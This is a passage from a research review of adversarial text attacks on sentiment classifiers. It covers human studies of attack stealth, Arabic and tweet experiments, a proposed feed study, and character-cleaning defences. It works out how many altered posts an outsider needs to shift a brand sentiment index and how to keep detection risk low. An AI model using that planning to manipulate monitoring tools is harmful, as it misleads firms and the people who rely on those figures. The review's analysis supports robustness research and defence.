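|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | 3.44 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% | 3.06 |
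| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% | 2.64 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% | 2.88 |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% | 2.72 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% | 2.40 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 2.71 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% | 2.26 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% | 2.34 |
| All altered | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% | 2.60 |

Readers disagreed with the dataset's label for 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. The validity of texts altered by FGA, IGA, Kuleshov and TextFooler did not differ significantly from that of unaltered texts.

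BAE and CLARE were among the least suspicious attacks, but readers gave their texts the original label barely more often than chance. This fits the weakness described earlier, that a language model proposes words that suit the sentence but may mean the opposite of the original. TextFooler, by contrast, usually kept the sentiment but made the text look odd.

An attack on a post that people read has to avoid both failures. Based on the averages, between 11.5% and 39.7% of the altered texts could have done so. The paper doesn't report how often the two failures overlap, but this could be calculated from the questionnaire answers that Dyrmishi (2023) published in the data file *ACL_2023_Human_Study_Adversarial_Text.7z*.

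### Finding the changed words

When participants didn't know how many words had changed, they found 45.3% of the changed words. This figure covers only texts they already suspected, because they weren't asked to find changed words in the others. If the other texts had about as many changed words each, participants identified roughly 27% of all the changed words they read.

Participants who were told exactly how many words had been changed found 52.4% of them. Picking that many words at random would find, on average, a share equal to the text's perturbation rate, which would have been a little under a quarter, judging by the mix of texts in this part of the survey. Readers clearly did much better than guessing, but they still missed almost half the changed words, even though they also knew that a program had altered the text.

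The mix of texts also affects the main figure for suspicion. Dyrmishi and colleagues tried to draw texts evenly from eight levels of perturbation, up to 40% of the words, to see how the amount of change affects readers. As a result, about 63% of the judgements of altered texts in the first part concerned texts with more than a fifth of their words changed. Several of the attacks described earlier changed only 4% to 15% of the words on average.

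Suspicion rose with the number of changed words, so the average of 60.3% probably overstates how suspicious a lightly altered post would look. FGA and IGA also look better than they might otherwise, because they cannot change more than 20% of the words. Validity showed no correlation with the amount of change. A review can keep its opinion after ten poor synonym replacements or lose it after one well-placed replacement.

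### Unclear meaning, and a grammar result that may be backwards

Readers were more likely to suspect an altered text when they found its meaning less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated "not clear", 75.7% of those rated "barely clear", 56.7% of those rated "almost clear", and 25.5% of those rated "very clear". The last figure is only about four percentage points above the rate for unaltered texts, so altered reviews that readers found very clear attracted little extra suspicion. However, the same person gave both answers about each text, so a general feeling that something was off could have both lowered the clarity rating and raised suspicion.

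The grammar result is harder to accept. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people noticed grammar errors more often in altered texts they took for genuine than in those they thought a computer had altered. They conclude that perceived grammar errors don't explain suspicion. They base this on the share of texts that readers suspected, which was 44.6% when readers said they noticed grammar errors, 73.0% when they said they didn't and 63.6% when they weren't sure.

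The paper takes "yes" to mean that the text contains errors, but the question was "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If the columns record the answers as participants gave them, "yes" means that the grammar was fine. Readers then suspected 73.0% of the texts they considered ungrammatical and 44.6% of those they considered grammatical, as one would expect.

This second reading also resolves two other oddities in the paper. The first is that the ranking of attacks reverses between two similar questions. According to the published table, CLARE's texts contained errors most often (53.8%) and BERT-Attack's least often (23.7%). When participants also saw the originals and were asked whether the attack had introduced errors, CLARE had the lowest rate (16.4%) and BERT-Attack the highest (55.4%). Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.9. It would be strange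 if the attacks that added the fewest errors consistently produced the most ungrammatical texts. If the first column instead shows the share of texts that readers considered grammatical, the answers to the two questions are consistent.

The second oddity is that participants supposedly reported fewer errors as more words changed, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found more. The paper concludes that people and grammar checkers disagree. But the survey answers were probably coded in reverse, in which case both found more errors as more words changed. The public answers could confirm this. Until somebody checks them, the survey shouldn't count as evidence that bad grammar doesn't make readers suspicious.

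### One set of ratings, two suspicion rates

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni and colleagues collected 3,715 ratings of film-review sentences on a scale from 1 (least suspicious) to 5 (most suspicious), which can record mild unease that a yes-or-no question would miss. Unaltered sentences averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42, so on average readers leaned towards thinking that even the altered sentences were genuine.

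Converting such ratings into a suspicion rate requires a cut-off. The low cut-off in the table counts any rating above 1 as suspicious, while the high one counts only stronger suspicion. The table includes the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues for comparison.

| Ratings | Altered texts counted as suspicious | Unaltered texts counted as suspicious | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tonni and colleagues, high cut-off | 27% | 17% | 10 points |
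| Tonni and colleagues, low cut-off | 71% | 61% | 10 points |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues, yes or no | 60.3% | 21.4% | 38.9 points |

A suspicion rate means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered texts that the same readers suspect. An attacker could quote the 27% as proof of stealth and a critic could quote the 71% as proof that readers see through the attack, even though both figures come from the same readers and texts. The difference between altered and unaltered texts is 10 points in either case.

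Let H be the share of altered texts that readers suspect and F the false-alarm rate. If half the texts are altered, readers judge correctly in

(H + 1 − F) / 2

of cases. That gives 69.4% for Dyrmishi and colleagues, nearly the same as the 69.2% that Morris and colleagues found for TextFooler, and 55% for Tonni and colleagues at either cut-off. Guessing would give 50%.

The choice of attacks doesn't fully explain why one group of readers did so much better than the other. For TextFooler alone, readers in the graded study gave a 4 or 5 to only 21.2% of sentences, while participants in the 2023 survey suspected 61.5%. One likely cause is that the survey's selection favored heavily altered texts. Another is that a five-point scale lets an unsure reader give a low score without committing to "human". Neither study varied these features separately, so the size of each effect is unknown.

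### What changes when readers see the original

Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, showed readers the original and altered versions of each text, with the changed words in colour, and asked them to rate how close the two were, from 1 ("very close") to 5 ("very different"). TextFooler produced all the altered texts. The average rating was 2.94 for 603 pairs of film-review sentences and 2.82 for 1,800 pairs of customer reviews from the website Trustpilot. The attack on the Trustpilot reviews was designed to hide the writer's gender, not the sentiment.

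Readers rated the same film-review sentences for suspicion and for closeness to the original. When readers saw only the altered sentence, 69% of the sentences scored 1 or 2, meaning that they aroused little suspicion. When readers could compare it with the original, only 42% scored 1 or 2 for closeness. The two conditions roughly resemble a follower who sees one odd post and a moderator who has the original beside it, but the two scales measure different things, and colours marked every change in the comparison.

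The two judgements were related (r = 0.58), but a small, faithful change could still produce an unnatural phrase. TextFooler, for example, changed "a markedly inactive film" to "a markedly idling film". The pair scored 1 for closeness, the best possible, but the altered sentence scored 4 for suspicion when it appeared alone.

Altered names, wrong word forms and stray foreign words looked especially odd to the researchers. In one review, cables imported "from the us and china" became yarn "from the us and porcelain". On Trustpilot, only altered names had a statistically significant effect, lowering a pair's closeness score by about 0.3 points. All three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, so much of what readers dislike about altered text has other causes.

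The researchers then made TextFooler avoid these changes and had people rate new versions of the 449 Trustpilot texts that had scored 4 or 5. The new versions got lower, and therefore better, scores in 247 cases, and the overall average fell from 2.82 to 2.54. The improvement is probably real for some texts, such as the one that got "china" back. But the average includes a new rating only where it was better than the old one, so it was bound to fall. Texts picked for their bad scores also tend to score better when rated again, especially when readers disagree, and all three readers gave the same score to only 7% of the Trustpilot pairs that had three ratings. Rating the old versions again would have shown how much of the improvement came from chance.

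### Why sentiment is easier to lose than abuse

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, compares how well sentiment and toxicity survive the changes to a text. Five workers rated each of 5,581 altered texts from 1 to 5 for either sentiment or toxicity. A text counted as keeping its original label if its median rating fell on the same side of 3 as that label, or at exactly 3 for neutral tweets.

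| Altered texts | Label kept |
|---|---|
| Tweets about climate change (sentiment) | 48.3% |
| Short film reviews (sentiment) | 50.7% |
| Long film reviews (sentiment) | 52.4% |
| Three sets of abusive comments and posts | 80.7% to 81.3% |

This gap exists because attacks on reviews often start by changing the words that carry the opinion, and many of those words have opposites that fit the same sentence. One attack in the collection changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and another changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied". In both cases, the classifier's new label is arguably correct.

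An insult is harder to reverse by accident than the sentiment of a review. When one attack replaced "moron" with "cretin", the comment stayed just as abusive. Another attack replaced "moron" with "moon", but the comment also called its targets fools with no brains. Hostile comments often repeat their insults, while a short review may contain only one judgement. A comment also still counts as abusive if it becomes somewhat milder, whereas a mildly negative review can easily move to the midpoint of the rating scale.

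Still, sentiment probably survives more than about half the time. Attacks that alter characters should rarely reverse an opinion, yet they often did little better than word replacements in this test. One that swaps letters for similar-looking ones apparently preserved the sentiment of only 35% of long film reviews. That figure comes from about 45 reviews, so it could be off by about 14 points, but even 49% would be surprisingly low. TextFooler scored 43% on short film reviews and 41% on long ones, compared with 85.9% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, where readers had to choose between positive and negative.

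The scoring rule explains some of this, since readers who find a text mixed or confusing will tend to choose 3, which counts as a lost label. Part of the pattern could also come from workers who favoured high numbers whatever they read. A high number was always right for the abuse sets, where every text was originally toxic, but for sentiment it was right only when the text was positive. Ratings of unaltered texts would have revealed both problems, but nobody collected any. The direction of the gap makes sense, but its size is uncertain.

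In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators judged 690 rewritten claims as true, false or impossible to determine. Among the fifteen rewriting techniques that the researchers kept, 90.2% of the claims preserved their original label, and most of the rest became ambiguous rather than reversing. Counting unclear texts separately would also help in sentiment studies, because a complaint that has become hard to follow is a different failure from one that now reads as praise.

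This paper also dropped every technique that preserved 80% or fewer of the labels before running its experiments. This is a sensible way to avoid counting texts whose label changed as successes, but it means the 90.2% covers only the techniques that passed. The figure for all 23 would be lower.

### How the design changes the answer

Every study that asks readers whether a text is altered also tells them that it might be. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), which tested harmful text in unusual typography, acknowledges a similar problem. Its participants knew that they might see harmful language, which could have made them see more of it. The study therefore included control surveys that kept the warning but contained only harmless text. Such a control can measure how often the warning alone leads people to report harmful language, but not what they would notice without a warning.

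In *Breaking the Reviewer*, readers with experience of academic writing first judged whether a paper showed signs of an attack. They were then told that it had been attacked and tried to find the altered paragraph. Synonym replacements were still hard to locate. But a few changed words are much harder to spot in a whole paper than in a tweet, so the result doesn't carry over to short posts.

A longer text has more places to hide a change and leaves more evidence of the writer's opinion intact. But it also gives readers more chances to notice something odd, particularly if the attack needs more replacements to flip the label. The 2023 survey limited texts to 50 words, which makes it more relevant to social media than TextBugger's long reviews. The climate tweets in *TCAB* are even shorter, averaging 17 words.

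The share of altered texts is just as unrealistic in most studies as the warning. In the first part of the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, half the texts were altered. If a reader with the same habits scrolled through a feed where one post in a hundred was altered, only about 3% of the posts they suspected would actually be altered:

(0.603 × 0.01) / (0.603 × 0.01 + 0.214 × 0.99) ≈ 0.028

People reading a feed who were wrong 35 times for each time they were right would probably start to ignore their suspicions, and so would miss more of the altered posts.

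Language skill had a fairly small effect. In the same survey, readers with professional proficiency in English suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for people with limited working proficiency. The paper calls this higher accuracy but gives no false-alarm rates for the three groups, so the professional group might have been better at spotting changes or just more suspicious in general. Native speakers did best at picking out the changed words when they knew how many there were (53.8%, compared with 48.6% for the limited group). All three groups gave the original label between 70.7% and 72.6% of the time.

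Pay and attention checks matter because careless answers can distort the results. A participant who clicks "human" without reading makes an attack look stealthier, and one who picks a sentiment at random makes it look less valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited about half their participants through Prolific, a research recruitment site, paid them £3 each (about £9.89 an hour) and required them to pass two attention checks. The rest came through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the paper mentions no such checks for them.

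*TCAB* paid workers 20 cents for each long film review they rated. Asthana and colleagues set this pay so that workers would earn at least $15 an hour, which allows 48 seconds per review. The reviews averaged 231 words, so a worker earning that wage would have had to read nearly 290 words a minute and choose a rating instantly. Some workers probably skimmed, which would have made the midpoint an easy rating to choose.

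Researchers can also remove disagreement after collecting ratings. *TF-Attack* (2024) reports that ten crowd-workers correctly judged 93% of original long film reviews and 87% of altered ones. The researchers first showed the workers sample data to align their standards, and later excluded widely differing ratings from the averages. Excluding those ratings makes the averages steadier, but it may discard the rating of the one reader who found a text bizarre.

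Some studies ask readers a question that doesn't measure stealth, as in the experiment on true and invented stories described earlier. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) has the same limitation. Its 244 paid participants, who were given a short summary of the events, found altered stories as realistic as the originals, but they were not asked whether the text looked altered.

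### Measuring stealth in an ordinary feed

None of these studies measured what happens when people scroll past an altered post without expecting one. A study could do this with a private copy of a social media feed, filled with posts from a community the participants already read. The consent form would say that the study is about how people respond to posts and that some details would come later. Participants would skip, like, reply to or report posts as they normally do. At the end, the researchers would explain the alterations and let anyone withdraw their data.

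Each participant might see 200 posts over several sessions, of which four were altered. The altered posts should come from attacks run with the settings an attacker would really use, and each should have fooled the classifier in question. For every one of them, chance would decide which participants got the altered version and which got the original, and nobody would see both. The main result would be

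excess noticing = P(noticed | altered version) − P(noticed | original version)

where "noticed" means that the participant reported the post as fake or commented on its strange wording, without prompting. Genuine posts contain typos and clumsy phrases too, and the subtraction removes the attention that the original would have attracted anyway.

Questions about sentiment would have to come after the scrolling, because they encourage closer reading. Participants could then label a sample of posts as positive, negative, neutral or unclear. In a final stage, the researchers could reveal that some posts were altered and ask participants to find them, as *Breaking the Reviewer* did with papers. The gap between the first and last stages would show how much the warning in earlier studies affected their results. The researchers should also publish the answers for each post, so others can count the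 posts that both kept their sentiment and went unnoticed.

Such a study would have to be large because unprompted comments are rare. If 1% of people remarked on the original version of a post and 2% on the altered version, researchers would need about 2,300 views of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If each participant saw four altered posts, the study would need nearly 600 people, and somewhat more because one person's reactions are not independent of each other.

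A difference of one percentage point can matter for a post with a real audience, because one reply can point out the odd wording to everyone else. If 100 people read the altered post and each independently has a 2% chance of remarking on it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. For the original, with a 1% chance per reader, it is 63%. The attacker's risk therefore depends on how many people see the post as well as on how odd it looks, but a panel's average suspicion rate doesn't account for audience size.

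## Whether the results hold for real posts and current models

Most of the evidence on stealth comes from film and business reviews and small classifiers from 2018 to 2020, and recent work has not filled the gap in evidence on real posts and current models. In December 2025, Enhos and colleagues still tested their attack mainly on BERT and long film reviews, where it flipped up to 99.7% of labels by changing about 5% of the words. Five English teachers assigned the original label to an average of 95.6 out of 100 altered sentences, but often described the writing as "clunky" or "unnatural". Enhos and colleagues warn that slang, emoji, hashtags, stretched-out words and switches between languages could make the attack's substitutions less effective on social media, though attackers could respond by preparing a separate list of substitutions for each platform.

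### How posts differ from reviews

Changing one word can easily remove the opinion from a short post, but it may also be enough to fool the classifier, which has less text to use. Informal spelling hides typos better than it hides thesaurus synonyms.

Hashtags restrict the attacker much as brand names do, because a monitoring tool may not collect a post with an altered tag. The same is true of Twitter's cashtags, which mark posts about a company with a dollar sign and its stock symbol. An attacker who leaves the tag intact shows the odd wording to people who follow the subject. The attacker can also add emoji without changing any words.

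The classifier may also differ. One trained on tweets has already processed a lot of slang and bad spelling, so a misspelling that fools a model trained on edited prose may not work on it.

### Word changes in tweets

*Breaking BERT* used 27,481 tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. The attack had full access to the classifier and tried only to disguise negative tweets. It replaced two words on average, with a reported success rate of 64.86% on tweets the model had labelled negative. The model's accuracy fell from 80.33% to 70.29%, a small drop compared with most tests on reviews. *Breaking BERT* attributes the small drop to its emphasis on stealth, but attacking only one of three labels also limits how far accuracy can fall.

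The success rate overstates how often the attack turned a correct label into a wrong one. The 5,046 successes equal 18% of the collection, so if the accuracy figures cover all the tweets, many successes cannot have done this. The attack also targeted tweets that the model had wrongly labelled negative. An attempt counted as a success whenever confidence in "negative" fell below 0.5, although with three labels "negative" could still be the most likely one.

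No readers checked the results, and the only test of stealth was a similarity score of at least 0.9 from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which treated antonyms much like synonyms in earlier tests. Some of the published changes would probably go unnoticed on Twitter, such as "terrible headache" becoming "atrocious migraine". But few people would write "awesomely iffy quality" for "pretty bad quality". The method also corrects spelling, handles slang and expands contractions before the attack begins. The posted text would include these changes as well as the two new words, but the count of replaced words excludes them.

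### Misspellings that imitate social media

The attack in *An Efficient Character-Level Adversarial Attack Inspired by Textual Variations* (Khan, Ahmad and Sohn, 2023) imitates the way people write online. It drops vowels, spells words by sound, swaps letters for similar-looking symbols, and inserts or repeats characters. It cut BERT's accuracy on long film reviews from 93.08% to 0.68%, but all four of the paper's test datasets contained reviews or news, not social media posts.

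Five readers judged 200 short film-review sentences, 58% of them altered. They identified the sentiment correctly in 94.2% of the altered sentences and 96.0% of the originals. They also rated how much each sentence resembled social media text, giving the altered ones an average of 4.85 out of 5 and the originals 4.35.

Yet the readers identified 52.7% of the altered sentences, while wrongly flagging 17.8% of the originals. With both groups weighted equally, their accuracy was 67%, close to the 69% that other readers achieved with TextFooler's synonyms. The altered sentences looked like tweets, but readers could often tell that they had been altered. This is probably largely because abbreviated words stand out among film reviews in ordinary spelling. Among real posts, readers might miss more alterations or wrongly flag more originals, and either would make the attack stealthier.

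### Arabic tweets

The most varied test on real posts is in Arabic. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five models related to BERT on about 16,000 tweets in standard and dialectal Arabic, labelled positive or negative. They then tried six kinds of change. The table shows which models lost the most and the least accuracy under each.

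| Change | Largest fall in accuracy | Smallest fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Added vowel marks | AraBERT, 94% to 2% | MARBERT, 99% to 94% |
| Similar-looking letters | AraBERT, 94% to 0% | MARBERT, 99% to 86% |
| Spelling by sound or dialect | CaMeLBERT, 95% to 64% | MARBERT, 99% to 97% |
| Words proposed by a language model | XLM-T, 94% to 50% | AraBERT, 94% to 81% |
| Replaced conjunctions | AraBERT, 94% to 36% | MARBERT, 99% to 97.5% |
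| Paraphrase | MARBERT, 99% to 14% | mBERT, 87% to 28% |

MARBERT's resistance to altered spelling supports the idea that training matters. Alajmi and colleagues attribute this resistance to the model's training on many dialects and on tweets that mixed scripts. AraBERT, which was trained mainly on standard Arabic, almost stopped working when the program added vowel marks. But MARBERT's training did not protect it from rewording. It lost about 39 points when words were replaced and 85 when text was paraphrased.

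The study measured stealth only with edit distance and similarity scores, which don't measure how unusual a change looks in context. Arabic writers can usually omit vowel marks, and the original tweets had none, so a tweet full of them would have stood out in this collection. The marks can also change a word's meaning, so some of the new labels may have been right.

The paraphrase result has a larger problem. The paper concludes that the paraphrases kept their meaning, partly because they averaged 61.5% on this score:

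similarity = 1 − arccos(cos θ) / π

Here θ is the angle between the two texts' vectors. Vectors at right angles score 50% on this scale, compared with 0 on the ordinary cosine scale, so an average of 61.5% is weak evidence that the meaning survived. The paraphrases may also leave things out, because they came from a model built to write summaries. Without human readers to judge the paraphrases, we can't tell how much of the average 76-point fall came from classifier errors and how much from tweets that no longer expressed the same sentiment.

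The researchers also removed emoji and punctuation before training, so even this study of real tweets omits part of what makes them tweets.

### Emoji

*Emoti-Attack* (Zhang, 2025) adds strings of emoji around the text without changing any words. The paper calls this a "zero-perturbation" attack, although readers can see the emoji. Its stealth depends on emoji being too common to raise suspicion. The targets included BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the tests used emotion and emoji labels instead of positive and negative ones, and no readers judged the results.

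How readers interpret a post matters here because emoji often carry the sentiment. *Beyond a Single Sentiment Score* (2026) estimated that emoji on Twitter replaced a sentiment word, rather than decorating text that already had one, 76.5% of the time at the start of a tweet and 91.6% at the end. For example, "My flight is tomorrow now" could be good or bad news, and a crying face shows that it is bad. A classifier that changes its label after someone adds the face has classified the post correctly.

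Sarcasm can let an attacker add an emoji without changing the sentiment that people read. Followers may see a smiling face after a furious complaint as part of the complaint, while a classifier might treat it as praise. Many people write such posts without meaning to fool a classifier, so a deliberate attack would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary post. The attacker also might not need to search for anything more elaborate.

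### Large language models as sentiment classifiers

Misspellings seem to be getting less effective as models improve. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, cites a 2021 test in which artificial misspellings reduced RoBERTa's accuracy in sentiment analysis by 30%. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews later tests and describes GPT-4 as the most resistant model, approaching human ability. But these tests included translation, and random typos do less harm than ones chosen to change a particular label. *Robustness of Large Language Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested character changes on GPT models used as sentiment classifiers, though again with film and business reviews.

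Results for synonym changes are less consistent. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow) reports that TextFooler and BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa or Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions. TextFooler succeeded 93.75% of the time against BERT, but that BERT model was already a poor classifier. It was right on only 48% of the texts before the attack and 3% afterwards. The zero success rate against RoBERTa also conflicts with the findings of Khan and colleagues, who found it harder to fool than older networks but still vulnerable. The zero is probably due more to the set-up than to immunity to synonyms.

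The attack in *LBA* flipped most of GPT-4o's labels on short film reviews. A model that can handle bad spelling can apparently still be misled by well-chosen words.

Paraphrasing also remains effective against models adapted to finance. *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, a Substack post by tommijohnsen, describes a study by Turetken and Leippold in which GPT-4o rephrased financial sentences. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% for FinBERT, a small classifier, and from 99.2% to 78.5% for FinGPT, a larger language model. FinBERT was trained on the same collection of sentences, which probably inflated its original score, and some of the drop might have occurred with any unfamiliar sentence. The account is second-hand, and the sentences were not social media posts.

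The newest general-purpose models in these attack tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Arslan's *Sentiment Analysis Benchmark Testing* compared ten newer models on unaltered text in June 2026. GPT 5.5 did best, with an average accuracy of 80% across sentiment, emotion, irony, hatefulness and offensiveness, and Minimax M2.7 did worst, with 72%. Even current models therefore often disagree with the reference labels when no text has been altered, although some of those labels may be doubtful. It is still unknown how much better these models resist synonyms and paraphrases chosen to change their output. The older results remain the relevant ones for the many firms that keep small classifiers because they are cheap.

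### One word in one retweet

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, tested an attack closer to what a social media user could do. Most attacks edit the text the classifier will read, but users can't edit other people's tweets. This attack left the existing tweets unchanged and added an altered copy of one of them, which the paper treats as a retweet.

The attack targeted three models, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, which combine tweets with past prices to predict whether a stock will rise or fall the next day. They are not sentiment classifiers, but they use posts for a similar purpose. The data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. With one added retweet and one replaced word, the attack reversed the following percentages of correct predictions.

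| Model | Random attack | Better of two planned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Some of the effect came just from adding a retweet, especially with FinLSTM. Adding more retweets or changing more words strengthened the attack only a little. One retweet could matter so much partly because the models had few tweets. The collection held 57,533, little more than one per stock per trading day.

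These success rates are well below the 90% or more that attacks achieve on reviews, but the forecasts were only slightly better than chance to begin with. Xie and colleagues put the accuracy of the best models of the time at about 60%. If an attack reverses 16.8% of such a model's correct predictions, its accuracy falls to 0.60 × 0.832, or about 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

The researchers then simulated an investor who started with $10,000 and followed Stocknet's predictions. Each day, the investor divided the money among the shares that the model predicted would rise, and sold them a day later. After about two years, the portfolio was worth $3,200 less with the attack than without it.

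That figure depends on several favourable assumptions:

- The attacker could see inside the model, and the model always collected the altered retweet.
- The researchers attacked only predictions that turned out to be right. A real attacker can't know the next day's prices. If the attack also reversed 16.8% of the wrong predictions, accuracy would fall from 60% to about 57% instead of 50%.
- The data left out days when a share moved by about half a percent or less, which an investor also couldn't know in advance.
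- The investor never questioned a prediction, and the paper describes no charge for trading costs.

The first and last points make the attack easier or the trading simpler than they would be in practice. If the simulation followed the same rule as the other tests, the second point could account for much of the loss.

The paper argues that the altered tweets would very likely get past both human checks and Twitter's moderation, but it tested neither. In its main example, a company's details were "expected to be filled in on Tuesday", and the attack changed "filled" to "exercised", which makes the sentence ungrammatical. The attack copies an existing tweet, so the original is also likely to be in the same feed, and readers who follow the stock could compare the two versions. Readers of altered posts can rarely do this.

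### What it takes to move an average

Single posts matter much less when an index collects thousands of them. Suppose a monitoring tool gathers 10,000 posts about a brand and its classifier labels 6,000 of them positive. To move the reported share from 60% to 55%, an attacker has to flip

10,000 × (0.60 − 0.55) = 500 labels

This assumes that the attacker wrote 500 of the 6,000 positive posts. An outsider would have to add posts instead. If they all look positive to people but the classifier labels none of them positive, the number needed, n, satisfies

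6,000 / (10,000 + n) = 0.55

which gives about 909. The public would then see a brand with about 63% positive posts, while the tool reported 55%.

Failures make the job much harder, because every post that doesn't fool the classifier counts as praise. If s is the success rate, the attacker needs

n = 500 / (s − 0.45)

At a success rate of 65%, the attacker needs 2,500 posts to bring the share down to 55%. At 45% or below, no number of posts is enough. The success rate here is the one against the tool's own classifier, which the attacker may never be able to test. Enhos and colleagues found that the most effective substitutions differed between types of model, so success against a substitute model may not carry over to the tool's classifier.

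Stealth changes with scale as well. Suppose each altered post has only a 1% chance of leading somebody to report its wording, independently of the others. With 500 posts, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

For a 95% chance of no reports, the attacker would need to keep the risk per post to about one in 10,000. None of the reader studies could measure a risk that small.

A single report might not expose the campaign, because it could look like a complaint about a typo. Someone has to connect the posts, which is easier when they repeat the same wording, as posts from an efficient attack tend to. The attack by Enhos and colleagues picks substitutions from a ranked dictionary, so the same unusual words would recur unless the attacker used weaker substitutions. The accounts behind the posts may also reveal the campaign, however good the wording is.

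A change in the index can also reveal the attack. If the 10,000 posts were a random sample of opinion, chance would usually move the index by no more than about one percentage point. A sudden five-point fall would be obvious, though an analyst might attribute it to bad news. A half-point fall requires flipping only 50 labels and would look like ordinary variation, but it might not benefit the attacker much. An attack on a little-discussed stock avoids this trade-off, because one post can change the result without forming any pattern.

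### Evidence of use outside the laboratory

None of the studies in this section documents a case of someone using adversarial text against a sentiment system in operation. Their examples of real harm do not involve such attacks.

Xie and colleagues describe how a hacker took over the Associated Press's Twitter account in April 2013 and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The stock market lost $136 billion in value within 60 seconds. The researchers say this was not an adversarial attack. The post was in plain English, and a classifier would have been right to label it negative.

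Alsmadi and colleagues mention two real cases, but neither involved a sentiment classifier. Russian troll accounts targeted people around the 2016 US election, and Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after it posted racist tweets. The closest parallel is Khan and colleagues' observation that people often insert characters into abusive words to get past automatic filters. This is real evasion by ordinary users, but it targets a moderation filter, and the users can often see whether it worked.

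Researchers have fooled commercial sentiment services, as Pajola and Conti did with altered tweets in 2021, but this does not show that anyone has attacked one in practice. The lack of reported cases does not rule out attacks, because a successful one would leave a slightly wrong number on a customer's dashboard, and the customer would have little reason to check the posts behind it.

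## Cleaning the text and hardening the classifier

A firm can make attacks on its sentiment classifier harder even if it can't detect them. It can clean or rewrite every post before classifying it, or train the classifier to give an altered post the same label as the original. Neither approach requires finding the altered posts, but both also apply to every genuine post.

When few posts are altered, a defence's small side effects can outweigh its benefits. Suppose attackers have altered one post in 1,000, and a defence repairs every altered post but makes the classifier misread an extra 1% of the genuine ones. For every 1,000 posts, the defence corrects at most one label and adds about ten errors. It can still be worthwhile, because an attacker's errors all push a sentiment index in the same direction, while the defence's errors may partly cancel out. But a defence needs to be judged on genuine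 posts as well as altered ones.

### Removing and replacing characters

Character cleaning undoes changes that exploit differences between how text is stored and how it is displayed. Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need to sanitise their input just as conventional software does. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, measured how much performance cleaning restores, though for nine detectors of machine-written text and not for sentiment classifiers. Their cleaner removes invisible characters, replaces lookalikes using a table of 47 pairs and reduces repeated spaces to one. It also applies a form of Unicode normalization that merges characters with the same meaning but a different appearance, such as plain and decorative letters.

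Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the texts with invisible characters. The rest differed only because normalization also changed some of the original characters. One detector, set to flag 1% of unaltered human writing, flagged 98.5% of it once it contained invisible characters, and 1.0% after cleaning. Formatting tools can insert such characters without the writer's knowledge, so cleaning also helps people who aren't attacking anything.

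Lookalike characters were harder to clean up. Cleaning restored only 31% of those texts exactly, but the detectors regained between 86% and 104% of their original detection rate. A much larger table published by Unicode replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the small one. However, it failed to restore detection because its replacements were not always the letters the writer meant. It also raised false alarms on unaltered human text for four of the nine detectors.

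A cleaner can't undo reordering and deletion attacks just by stripping out the control characters, because the classifier still receives the words in their scrambled stored order, or with the characters that the display had erased. The cleaner has to apply the control characters as display software does, then pass on the resulting text.

### What cleaning does to ordinary posts

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on machine-written text, uses a more thorough cleaner. It removes accents and all other combining marks, along with every Unicode "format character", a category that includes invisible joiners and direction controls. This would damage some genuine social media posts.

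Stripping invisible characters from text can change what an emoji means. Unicode builds the sighing face from a surprised face, an invisible joiner and a puff of air. If a cleaner removes the joiner, the classifier receives the surprised face and the puff of air as separate emoji. A mending heart likewise becomes an ordinary red heart followed by a bandage, which the classifier may treat as affection. A cleaner can avoid this by keeping joiners that belong to a recognised emoji.

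Removing accents can also change a post's sentiment. It turns the German "schön" (beautiful) into "schon" (already), so a compliment may lose its only positive word. Removing vowel marks from Arabic or Hebrew does little harm, since most posts have none, and it would remove the added marks that defeated AraBERT. But Persian, which uses the Arabic script, needs an invisible character inside many words to stop two letters from joining, and a cleaner that removes it introduces a spelling error.

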